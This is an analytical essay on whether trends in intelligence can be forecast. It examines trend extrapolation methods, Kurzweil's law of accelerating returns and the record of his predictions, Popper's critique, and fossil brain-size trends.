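# Is the Long-Run Trend in Intelligence Predictable? What Trend Forecasts Can and Cannot Support

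## What a trend forecast claims and how it can be tested

Forecasts of intelligence take a number that stands for mental ability and extend its past growth into the future. The number may be the brain volume of a fossil species, a population's IQ scores, or the scores of AI systems on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Few forecasters claim to know which species, invention or AI system will come next, but some hold that the broad course is predictable. Can anyone forecast the growth of intelligence without being able to forecast its particular steps?

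The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that progress as a whole follows a predictable long-run trend, but the philosopher Karl Popper rejected such predictions for a large class of cases. In his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, quoted in the blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper argued that nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on the growth of knowledge. He still allowed predictions that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". A careful trend forecast is a prediction of this kind, that the numbers will stay on their curve if the process behind them continues.

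A trend forecast predicts that a measured quantity will keep following a curve fitted to its past. An outcome forecast predicts that a particular event, invention or social effect will happen, often by a date. For example, a forecaster can use past winning times in the Olympic 100 metres to estimate the next one without knowing who will enter, but cannot use them to predict who will win. *Longitudinal Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Sprint Performance (1976–2035)* uses the ten best results of each season between 1976 and 2023, about 480 entries per event. Champions retired and other runners replaced them throughout those years, yet the elite level stayed stable enough to model.

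Some quantities are easier to forecast than others. *What can be forecast?*, a section of the textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, contrasts the time of tomorrow's sunrise, which forecasters can predict very precisely, with tomorrow's lottery numbers, which they cannot predict at all. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Forecasting* (2024) lists the four factors behind such differences: how well forecasters understand the causes, how much data they have, how closely the future resembles the past, and whether the forecast can change the result.

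### The four parts of a trend forecast

Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, describe trend extrapolation as finding the line or curve that best fits the historical data and then extending it. But a forecast about intelligence needs four parts: a measure (the number on the plot), a curve, an assumption that the process behind the data will persist, and a bridge (the assumption that links a level of the measure to an outcome in the world). Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

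A measure fails when the score rises as forecast but no longer reflects the ability it is meant to measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, gives an example from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Other researchers hid some of the answer options and found that GPT-4 could guess the missing ones 57% of the time, which suggests that the test questions may have been in its training data. A forecaster could have predicted the 86.4% score exactly and still have overestimated what GPT-4 knew.

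The choice of curve alone can determine the forecast. In Atkinson and colleagues' model of Olympic sprint times, women eventually outrun men. *Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games* instead uses a curve that approaches a limit for each sex, and women always remain slower, with the gap settling at about 14%. The limit for women is less certain than the limit for men because women first ran the Olympic 100 metres in 1928, so the data cover 19 Games for women and 26 for men.

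Past data cannot settle whether the process will persist. Popper held that a trend lasts only while certain specific conditions last, in a passage reproduced on the essay website Farnam Street. Jordan (1963) concluded in *Philosophy and Ideology* that forecasters can never be sure they have found all the conditions a trend depends on, so they cannot tell how long it will continue. When one of those conditions changes permanently, the process undergoes a structural break, a lasting change after which the old curve no longer applies. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) openly assumes that the trend in AI will persist. It describes six years of predictable improvement with more computation and training data and calls the trend steady enough for institutions to plan for, but concedes that a plateau could still come.

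Trend forecasts often turn into outcome forecasts without notice, through an assumption about how the trend leads to the outcome. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: an AI capability exists somewhere, organisations deploy it widely, and society measurably changes. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Someone who had forecast the spread of electric motors perfectly could therefore have misdated their economic effect by a generation. Software may not have the same lag, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The analogy with electricity is therefore also a doubtful basis for dating AI's effects, because it may put them too late.

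### Growth curves and doubling times

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every year and exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year. Exponential growth therefore has a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic forecast must fail by that date. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts nearly exponential, stops steepening at its inflection point and levels off at a ceiling.

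The table shows one curve of each kind, all passing through the same two observations, a value of 1 in year 0 and 2 in year 1.

| Curve | Formula | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 10 | Shape on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 | Flattens steadily |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1,024 | Straight line |
| Hyperbolic | 2/(2 − t) | 1 | 2 | None: infinite at year 2 | None | Bends upward |
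| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 10 | 10/(1 + 9 × (4/9)^t) | 1 | 2 | 5.6 | 9.97 | Nearly straight, then flat |

On a log scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Forecasters like log plots because exponential growth appears as a straight line, which is easy to extend. But the scale also makes large errors look small, so a point slightly below the line may be off by a factor of two.

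A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) per year. A doubling time of 7 months therefore gives growth of about 3.3 times a year, and a doubling time of 4 months gives 8 times a year. After three years, the slower trend has multiplied the quantity by about 35 and the faster one by 512. Dates are less sensitive to the doubling time than levels are, since the slower trend also reaches 512 times the starting value, after five and a quarter years instead of three. Both disagreements widen with the forecast distance, which is how far ahead the forecast reaches.

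Telling a sigmoid from an exponential early on is much harder than the table makes it look. The most common sigmoid, the logistic curve, follows the equation

dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y

where *k* is the growth rate and *L* the ceiling. While *y* is small compared with *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dy/dt = ky, which is plain exponential growth. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, draw the consequence: early data carry much information about *k* and almost none about *L* or the inflection point. They also construct a family of sigmoids in which the braking starts only at half the ceiling. Below that level the curves are identical whatever their ceilings, and even infinitely many perfect observations could not tell them apart.

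*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reaches a similar result in a different way. In that paper, early and middle data were in principle enough to estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve, but the range of plausible values was extremely wide.

According to Sandberg and colleagues, fitted sigmoids tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. They cite a peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak in late October of that year and total 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. This is a problem for both optimists and sceptics, because a straight line on a log plot does not rule out a ceiling just above the latest point or show how high a ceiling would be.

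### Four checks on reliability

Tsai and colleagues screened 5,498 articles for studies that applied quantitative trend extrapolation to technology, and 25 met their criteria. They report that no method is generally accepted as the best. To judge how far to trust a particular forecast, a reader has to look at how its makers tested it.

The usual evidence is in-sample fit, which is how closely a curve matches the data it was fitted to. A poor fit can rule a curve out, but a good fit shows only that the curve is one possible description of the past. The table above has four curves that fit perfectly. A model with enough parameters can always do so, according to workshop slides from DHIS2, a health-data platform. Sandberg and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known processes and tried to identify the right model from the fit. Measures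 of fit alone were an inadequate guide.

A hindcast fits the curve to data up to some past date and compares its forecast with what followed. It can show how large a method's errors would have been when forecasting a given distance ahead. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a study of how costs fall as production accumulates, takes six years of data, estimates the parameters from the five yearly changes, forecasts every later year on record, and notes the errors, then repeats the process for every other starting date. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) prefer this test because it measures predictive power directly and so resists overfitting, the tailoring of a curve to accidents in the data. They also derive a formula for the size of the errors.

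Hindcasts also have weaknesses. Forecasts from different starting dates overlap, so a hundred errors for one technology amount to far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. A hindcast can also use information that a real forecaster would not have had, as when the experience-curve study gave its models the true later production figures. Finally, the record has to be long enough. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, from the same textbook as the sunrise example, advises holding back at least as much data as the longest forecast requires. Six years of AI measurements therefore cannot test a ten-year forecast, even if they support a one-year forecast well.

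A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability. XYZ Homework's *Forecast evaluation methods* gives the example of an 80% interval, which should contain the actual value with a probability of 0.8. Such intervals are calibrated if, over many forecasts, about 80 in every 100 contain the actual value. Checking calibration can show whether a forecaster's stated uncertainty matches the real errors, but a single forecast provides almost no evidence of it. Sarma and colleagues raise this difficulty for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AGI's arrival is a single event, so there is no series of past forecasts to score, and forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term questions may not be well calibrated on this one.

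Knowing the mechanism that produces the growth can show why a trend should continue and what would end it. Of the four checks, only this one can warn of a structural break before it appears in the data. In *Causal Forces Structuring Knowledge for Time Series Extrapolation* (1993), Armstrong and Collopy tested whether such knowledge improves forecasts of 104 annual economic and demographic series. They sorted the causal forces on each series into five types, including forces that support the current trend and forces that oppose it. House prices may be an example of support, since buyers may take a rise as a reason to expect further rises. The paper gives staff losses as an example of opposition: when more people leave, employers raise pay and the losses slow. Weighting the forecasts by these forces made them more accurate on average, with the largest gains where the forces were clear.

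According to *Rule Based Forecasting* (2020), a method built on such knowledge had errors a third smaller than those of a simple average of several extrapolations under ideal conditions, but did no better otherwise. Sandberg and colleagues ran a smaller test on 500 simulated sigmoids with a true ceiling of 1, using five noisy early observations from each. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This is weaker evidence for the value of knowing the growth rate than the averages suggest, because the estimates were more scattered when the rate was known, and the test only allowed ceilings from 0 to 2, a range already centred on the right answer.

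### Why every forecast is of a stand-in

Intelligence has no agreed unit like the metre for length, so a forecaster must choose something countable in its place, and the choice can change the shape of the curve. For example, each time the intensity of a sound doubles, its decibel level rises by the same amount, because decibels count ratios. Physicists can convert between the two scales, but nobody has an underlying quantity of intelligence to convert to. "Intelligence is growing exponentially" therefore means nothing definite until the speaker names the measure. Scores on a benchmark marked in per cent must flatten as they near 100, regardless of what happens to the underlying ability.

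The choice of metric has already affected a dispute about language models. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Sarma and colleagues cite work in which the improvement looked smooth once researchers replaced pass-or-fail scoring with the probability that a model assigned to the right answer.

Researchers have tried to build a common scale. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided general intelligence into ten domains taken from a theory of human cognition, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the ability of a well-educated adult. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) defines its own "capability units" and reports a trend of 0.55 units a year. Such scales make forecasts testable, but each depends on its makers' decisions about what to include and how to combine it.

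Some AI researchers go further and object that there is no single dimension to track, because a system may write expert code and fail at elementary physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues accept only part of this. They answer that performing every task at the level of a human expert remains a coherent target, even if progress towards it is uneven. But the unevenness makes intermediate scores a poor guide to how much progress remains. A system that beats people in 80% of domains may be close to the target or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains.

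## Kurzweil's argument that progress as a whole is predictable

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who developed early systems for reading printed text by machine, began studying technology trends because a new product has to suit the conditions when it reaches the market, which may be years after work on it starts. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of one of his talks, he concluded from his charts that the combined result of very many projects can be known in surprising detail, even though the fate of a single project is always unknowable.

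Kurzweil (2006) named specific quantities for which he could make trend forecasts: the cost of a MIPS (the capacity to carry out a million computer instructions per second) in 2010, the cost of sequencing one base pair of DNA in 2012 and the resolution of brain scans in 2014. For each he offered a figure that was "likely to be correct".

Kurzweil also forecasts events. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) cites his repeated claims that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He calls the second event the Singularity, a period of technological change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. He thinks a trend in technology proves that the Singularity is inevitable.

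### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls that trend the law of accelerating returns. In his essay of that name (Kurzweil, 2001), he argues that progress speeds up through feedback, because people use the best methods of one stage to create the methods of the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design new chips. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself increases. He applies the same account to biological evolution and treats technology as its continuation.

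Kurzweil accepts that every method eventually reaches a limit. *Kurzweil's Law* (2004) describes the life of a method as an S-curve, or sigmoid. As one method nears its limit, money moves to its successor, which usually already has a small market. For example, engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by about 1960 transistors were already used in portable radios. On this account, the long-run exponential trend is a series of S-curves.

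Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after adjusting for inflation. The machines used five successive methods: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The points curve upward even on a log scale. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

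He also gives a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dV/dt = c₁c₂V, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computing, N, grow exponentially too. Knowledge now grows at the rate c₂NV, so the growth rate of V rises in step with N. The result is double exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking but the quantity stays finite at every date. (The solution printed in the essay simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly, but the formula he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

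The model depends heavily on its first assumption. Suppose computing power rises only with the square root of knowledge, because the easy improvements come first. With constant spending, knowledge then grows like t², and its growth rate falls towards zero. If power rises with the square of knowledge, growth becomes hyperbolic, as in a 1960 forecast of world population. Growth is steadily exponential only if power rises exactly in proportion to knowledge. Kurzweil calls this assumption conservative, since independent innovations multiply each other's effects, but he does not measure the relationship.

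His fitted formula for calculations per second per $1,000 is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's curve gives 0.00001 calculations per second per $1,000 for 1900 and about 2.5 billion for 2000. To relate computing power to intelligence, he estimates the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The curve reaches this level for $1,000 around 2023, and the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049. He adds that an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would move these dates by only a few years. This is true if the curve holds, because a quantity that doubles yearly grows a hundredfold in under seven years.

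The whole argument can be put as five premises and two conclusions:

1. Better technology speeds up the creation of still better technology.
2. When one method reaches its limit, another takes over in time to keep the growth going.
3. The resources that this growth needs will not run out in this century.
4. The successes and failures of individual projects largely cancel out in the total.
5. Therefore computing power per dollar will keep growing at least exponentially.
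6. Given enough computing power, researchers will find software that makes a machine as intelligent as a person, most plausibly by copying the design of the brain.
7. Therefore machines will match and then pass human intelligence at roughly predictable dates.

The sixth statement links the measure to the outcome, and the curve gives it little support. Kurzweil calls sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He expects brain scanning to supply the rest because scanners also improve exponentially, and he predicts that robots the size of blood cells will scan the brain from inside by 2030. But even with a detailed scan of a brain's wiring, researchers would still have to work out which features of the wiring matter.

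### What the gas analogy leaves out

Premise four needs a defence, since it seems odd that unpredictable projects should have a predictable combined result. Kurzweil defends it by comparing technology, with its many chaotic projects, to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the gas as a whole obeys the laws of thermodynamics very precisely because it contains trillions of trillions of molecules.

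Averages behave like this when the errors are independent. Suppose the gain from each of 100 projects has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the expected value) of 50%. If the projects' outcomes are unrelated, good and bad luck mostly cancel, and the average gain has a standard deviation of 50% divided by the square root of 100, or 5%.

But projects may also share their luck. If each of *n* projects has a standard deviation *s*, and every pair has a correlation *r*, then

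variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As the table shows, adding projects hardly reduces the uncertainty, because it shrinks only the second term in the bracket. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance for 100 projects is 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 0.052, so the standard deviation is about 23%, roughly what five independent projects would give.

| Number of projects | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.2 |
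|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8% | 16.5% | 26.5% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 22.4% |
| No limit | 0% | 5.0% | 22.4% |

A gas passes this test because the motion of one molecule is almost unrelated to that of another a short distance away. But technology projects share investors, suppliers and trained people, and are subject to the same physics. A recession, a war or a limit on how much heat a chip can shed would affect thousands of them at once. The projects also differ in size, unlike the molecules of a pure gas. If a single project accounts for half the total, the standard deviation stays above 25% no matter how many small independent projects make up the rest.

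Kurzweil responds to the problem of shared shocks by arguing that they have not shown up. The Long Now Foundation reports that at the 2005 talk he displayed a curve of American e-commerce revenue on which the dot-com boom and crash did not appear even as a blip. This is evidence that one financial shock did little lasting damage to one fast-growing series, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of shocks. If the chart used a log scale, as most of his do, a 20% fall would also have been hard to see.

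Even perfect averaging would explain only why a total is smooth, not why it should keep growing at the same rate. The gas laws can be used to calculate the pressure at a given temperature and volume, but not to predict whether someone will heat the container next year. Kurzweil's forecast is like a prediction about the heating. In his 2004 statement of the law of accelerating returns, he even insists that evolution is not a closed system, because he needs this to explain how order can increase without violating the second law of thermodynamics. The predictable gas in the analogy, however, is usually in a closed container.

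### Many routes and shared plans

A total can be predictable for reasons other than averaging. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives the example of a traveller. It may be very hard to predict where she will be an hour after setting out, but if all her likely routes lead to the same place, it may be easy to predict that she will have arrived after five hours.

Bostrom, a philosopher, applies this thought to technology in his Technological Completion Conjecture. He conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, funding one field rather than another changes the order in which capabilities arrive, but the neglected ones still come later, by an indirect route or once better instruments and understanding have made them easy.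 Kurzweil reasoned the same way about stem cells in 2005. He expected strict American rules to leave the pace of breakthroughs unchanged, because researchers could work abroad or find technical ways around the rules.

This kind of predictability fails if development stops, if a capability is physically possible but too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or if every way of reaching it depends on a technology that people could develop but never do. Bostrom allows for all three possibilities. He adds that obtaining a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it.

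Bostrom's conjecture also supports Kurzweil's argument less than it seems to. It contains no date or growth rate, and he considers it consistent with a replay of history in which the Industrial Revolution comes at a very different time or never comes. The conjecture supports forecasts of what people will eventually be able to do. Forecasting how much of something there will be by a given year, as a trend forecast does, would also require knowing the rate of progress.

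Planning can set the speed of progress, and the forecast known as Moore's law helped bring about the growth it described. In the mid-1970s Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every 24 months. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". From the 1990s chipmakers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps that set target dates for each generation of chips. A company that missed a date risked losing customers to one that met it, and a supplier could invest in new equipment because it knew when the chipmakers would want it.

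Kurzweil rejects Isaac's explanation as incomplete, because speed per dollar was already rising exponentially decades before anyone made integrated circuits. This is a fair point about the early part of his chart, since nobody had a roadmap in 1910. But the two explanations can apply to different periods, and growth was steadiest in the planned period. A planned trend lasts while the plan is physically possible and someone is willing to pay for it. When each new generation costs more to develop than customers will pay for, the companies change the plan, and nobody could have predicted that change from the previous thirty years of data points alone. Success in one coordinated industry also doesn't show that fields without a roadmap will grow as smoothly.

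### Popper's two objections

The philosopher Karl Popper argued against this kind of reasoning decades before Kurzweil's essay. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he attacked theories that claim to find laws of historical development. *Historical Laws*, a critical essay on the book, notes that Popper divided these theories into those that apply the methods of physics to society and those that reject those methods. Kurzweil's gas analogy puts him in the first group.

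Popper's first objection is that a trend is not a law. A ceramic cup shatters when dropped onto a hard floor, and we can test this repeatedly with other cups. Farnam Street uses a similar example to explain Popper and contrasts it with history, which happens only once. A historical trend describes particular events, and it can end. For example, a country's population may grow for centuries and then fall within a generation when the conditions behind its birth rate change.

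Kurzweil's argument is stronger than a simple extrapolation because he says what the growth depends on. It requires tools that help to make better tools, varied conditions that keep producing new options, and a new method whenever an old one reaches its limits. He calls the resources behind the first two "relatively unbounded" and expects the physical limits of computation to matter only after this century. The support for the third is much weaker. It consists of four past changes of method in computing, which do not guarantee that a fifth will come on time.

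The second objection, from Popper's 1957 preface, rests on the claim that nobody can predict future knowledge by scientific methods. Richard McDonough, in an essay on Popper and the historian Oswald Spengler, explains that such a prediction would require knowing something before coming to know it. A physicist in 1900 who could predict the content of general relativity would already have discovered it.

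Kurzweil could reply that a forecaster can predict the rate of progress without predicting its content. A publisher may know roughly how many novels will appear next year without being able to write any of them. In the same way, Kurzweil can forecast the price of computing in ten years without designing the chip. He too treats the content of new discoveries as unpredictable, since he wrote in 2004 that data stop being information when we can predict them from past data.

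This reply answers the second objection for narrow quantities such as cost per calculation. It does not answer the first, because computing power per dollar keeps doubling only if engineers discover methods that work, whereas novels can keep appearing at the same rate whatever they are about. Kurzweil recognised this when he defended his curve beyond the end of Moore's law, which he expected by 2019 at the latest. He supported his prediction about the rate with a prediction about future knowledge, saying that the next method was obviously three-dimensional circuits and giving carbon nanotubes as an example.

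The reply also does not support his outcome forecasts. Predicting that a machine will do everything a person can do by 2029 requires assuming that researchers will find the right software by then. The price of hardware may affect how many people look for that software and how many experiments they can afford, but it is not evidence of how hard the remaining problems are.

### The price-performance curve after 2001

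Kurzweil's charts show how well his curve fits the data used to draw it. His 2001 essay includes no hindcast or prediction intervals, so the clearest way to check the curve is against later hardware. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, makes one such comparison. Kurzweil had forecast that a machine costing about $6,000 in 2019 would perform 20 million billion calculations per second. The post compares this with an 18-core Apple iMac Pro, which cost over $10,000 and by the most generous count performed 11 trillion per second. The blogger puts the shortfall at about a thousandfold, though these figures give a ratio of about 1,800.

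The 2001 formula gives a somewhat lower forecast of about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second per $1,000 in 2019. The Apple machine delivered at most 1.1 × 10¹², about 500 times less. The formula reaches that lower figure around 2010, about nine years earlier. Measured from the formula's value for 2000, speed per dollar had doubled about every 2.2 years, whereas Kurzweil's curve required the doubling time to fall below one year. By this comparison, speed per dollar kept growing quickly, but the acceleration that distinguishes his law from plain exponential growth did not continue.

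A single workstation is too little evidence to judge the curve, and this choice favours the critic because graphics processors offer many more calculations for the same money. The unit is also in dispute. For the years after 2000, Kurzweil counted the simple calculations of a neural network, which he assumed to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. If that assumption is right, the 500-fold gap shrinks to about fivefold, or a little over two years of growth at his rate. Whether the curve held therefore depends on what counts as a calculation, and a forecast that leaves this undefined is compatible with almost any result.

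Kurzweil also expected a new technology to replace the flat silicon chip. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) called the prediction of carbon nanotube chips a total miss, since silicon still dominated in 2020.

### His dated predictions for 2009 and 2019

Armstrong, who studies predictions about AI, was dissatisfied with the ratings of Kurzweil's accuracy that he had found online, so he organised his own. He took 172 predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Another group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated them separately.

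Armstrong divided the same book's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements. Thirty-four volunteers gave 3,078 ratings in total, and 24 of them rated every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the totals, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Year predicted | Assessors | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
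|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The 2019 predictions did clearly worse, and the assessors rated 52% of them plainly false. The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they called false. These five were about virtual reality, including phone calls so lifelike that people could not tell whether the other person was physically present.

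The percentages depend partly on how Armstrong set up the test. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, his call for volunteers, told them to judge only accuracy and to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was. "People will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. A forecast of a devastating pandemic in 2018 would have counted as false or weakly false because it named the wrong year. Splitting the text also produced statements that were easy to get right. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first part false and the second part, which was hardly a prediction, true.

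Armstrong judged even a 30% success rate to be much better than chance. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing his own record, since Kurzweil had counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct, or 127 of 147 in another version. But nobody knows what the chance rate would be here. Other people's predictions from 1999, scored in the same way, would provide a baseline, but the study didn't include any. The predictions were also far from independent, which is the same problem as with correlated projects. If Moore's law continues, forecasts about laptops, supercomputers and software that needs fast hardware all tend to come true together, so the 172 statements provide much less evidence than 172 independent ones would.

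Kurzweil's defenders can point to some good forecasts. In the 1980s he expected a computer to beat the best human chess player in 1998, and one did in 1997. Readers of the assessments also suggested that he was right about the direction of change but that his dates were about ten years too early. That would fit the nine-year lag of the Apple machine, but it is hard to test because many of his predictions describe technologies that will stay in use once they arrive. His score will therefore rise with time even if his dates were poor.

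These scores bear on his trend forecasts only indirectly, because most of the statements are about outcomes. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019. The technology was ready, but people preferred to meet in person until the COVID-19 pandemic forced them apart in 2020. Even a perfect forecast of network speeds would have missed both the delay and the sudden change. The pattern of his errors is a bigger problem for his theory. The commenter who noted the failure of nanotube chips thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology and had done much better on software. If his foresight came from predictable hardware trends, we would expect him to have done better on hardware than on software, though the commenter's comparison is one reader's impression and not a count. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong,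 Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used the book as one of five case studies in judging AI predictions.

### The charge that he selected his examples

Critics also object that Kurzweil shows the technologies that grew exponentially and leaves out those that did not. Aviation is the usual counterexample. Aircraft moved from propellers to jets, just as computing moved from tubes to transistors, but the speed record for crewed jets dates from 1976, and the supersonic airliner Concorde retired without a faster successor. Others reply that speed is the wrong measure. Satellites took over much of the work of the fastest spy planes, airlines found supersonic flight uneconomic, and travel by car became much safer even though cars did not become much faster. But if supporters of Kurzweil's law may choose a new measure whenever the old one stalls, no stagnation could count against the law.

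Solar power shows how much the choice of measure matters. In 2011 Kurzweil noted that total solar output had doubled every two years for 20 years and that eight more doublings would meet all of the world's energy needs. At that rate, solar would get there in about 2027, but in 2026 it is still far from doing so. Critics objected at the time that he had switched from measuring cost to measuring total output. The cost of solar panels had halved only about once a decade, and output had grown much faster partly because it started from almost nothing and governments subsidised it.

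His adoption charts have a related weakness. Kurzweil reports that the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the American population and that the Web took seven years. But the Web ran on computer networks that researchers had been building since the late 1960s. Measured from then, adoption took decades, and the acceleration looks much less dramatic.

This objection applies less to the chart of 49 computers, because it covers a century and uses one measure for all the machines. But Kurzweil chose famous machines, and a machine may be famous because it was unusually powerful for its price. The growth rate may still be right if the famous machines were the leaders in every decade, but the line is too steep if the early ones are famous for being first and the later ones for being cheap. Ruling this out would require choosing the technologies and the measures before looking at the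 curves, and including technologies that stalled.

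## Brain size in evolution and IQ scores over a century

Drake (1981), in *Space Travel and Life Beyond the Earth*, compares evolution to a cork on the sea, pushed about by random waves while a current carries it steadily in one direction. Drake, an astronomer who searched for radio signals from other civilisations, thought fossil brains showed such a current, with intelligence continuing to rise while anatomy changes unpredictably. Kurzweil makes the same kind of claim about technology, using a century of data rather than half a billion years.

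### Measuring intelligence by brain size

Skulls preserve the approximate volume of a brain long after all trace of behaviour has gone. But large animals need large brains simply to run their bodies, so researchers compare each brain with the size they would expect for that body. Harry Jerison, who measured modern and fossil skulls for decades, introduced the encephalization quotient (EQ) for this purpose. For mammals, his formula is

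EQ = E / (0.12 × P^(2/3))

where *E* is brain mass and *P* is body mass, both in grams. An average living mammal has an EQ of 1. A person who weighs 65 kg has an expected brain mass of about 194 g, so an actual brain of 1,350 g gives an EQ of about 7. The National Science Foundation's *Humans and Dolphins* gives the same figure for humans and four to five for dolphins.

The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver notes in *Paleontological Tests* (2007) that the exponent may be about 2/3 or about 3/4. If one animal is 100 times as heavy as another, its expected brain is 22 times as heavy with the lower exponent and 32 times as heavy with the higher one. Switching to the higher exponent therefore cuts the larger animal's EQ by about a third relative to the smaller one's.

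EQ can also rise without brain growth. If a species' body mass halves and its brain stays the same size, its EQ rises by 59%. In *Origin and evolution of large brains in toothed whales*, Marino, McShea and Uhen (2004) tested fossils spanning 47 million years and found two significant increases in relative brain size. The first came with the origin of toothed whales and coincided with a decrease in body size. The second came with the origin of the group that includes dolphins, by 15 million years ago.

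### Russell's extrapolation

The Canadian palaeontologist Dale Russell became interested in the evolution of brain size through a small dinosaur that lived in Alberta 75 million years ago. Its brain was as large, relative to its body, as those of some living mammals. He collected the highest known relative brain size (encephalization) for successive periods, from worms and insects to early fish, mammals, apes and humans. In *Exponential Evolution* (1983), Russell argued that this maximum had grown exponentially and that other animals could reach the human level within about ten million years. He wanted to estimate how common intelligence is in the galaxy. If the growth depends on general biological processes, other planets with life and enough time should produce intelligent species too.

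Drake described Russell's trend as a remarkably steady rise lasting at least half a billion years. He thought it could even predict future levels of intelligence, as long as intelligent species did not change the rate themselves. But in Russell's earlier calculations, the growth of the maximum slowed about 230 million years ago. At the faster rate before then, animals would have reached the human level 60 million years ago. At the slower rate since, the climb from primitive animals would have taken 20 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe. Whether human intelligence looks overdue or almost impossible therefore depends on which period's rate is used.

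Russell also extended the curve 900,000 years into the future, which gave humans a brain about three times its present volume. Evidence since the last ice age does not show brains continuing to grow. DeSilva and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, reported that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the data and found no such decrease. However, a few thousand years is a short period for testing a 900,000-year forecast.

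Russell went beyond the trend in 1982, when he and the artist Ron Séguin built the "dinosauroid", a model of what the Alberta dinosaur might have become if it had survived. It stood 1.35 metres tall and looked much like a person. In *Humanoid Dinosaurs Revisited Again*, the palaeontologist Darren Naish argues that the dinosaur's descendants would instead have resembled bustards, large hawks or ground hornbills. Humans owe their shape to their primate ancestors, and a rising EQ would not have given a dinosaur a human body. Naish also considers Jerison's graphs out of date, partly because they are based on the assumption that every vertebrate group fits one of two lines.

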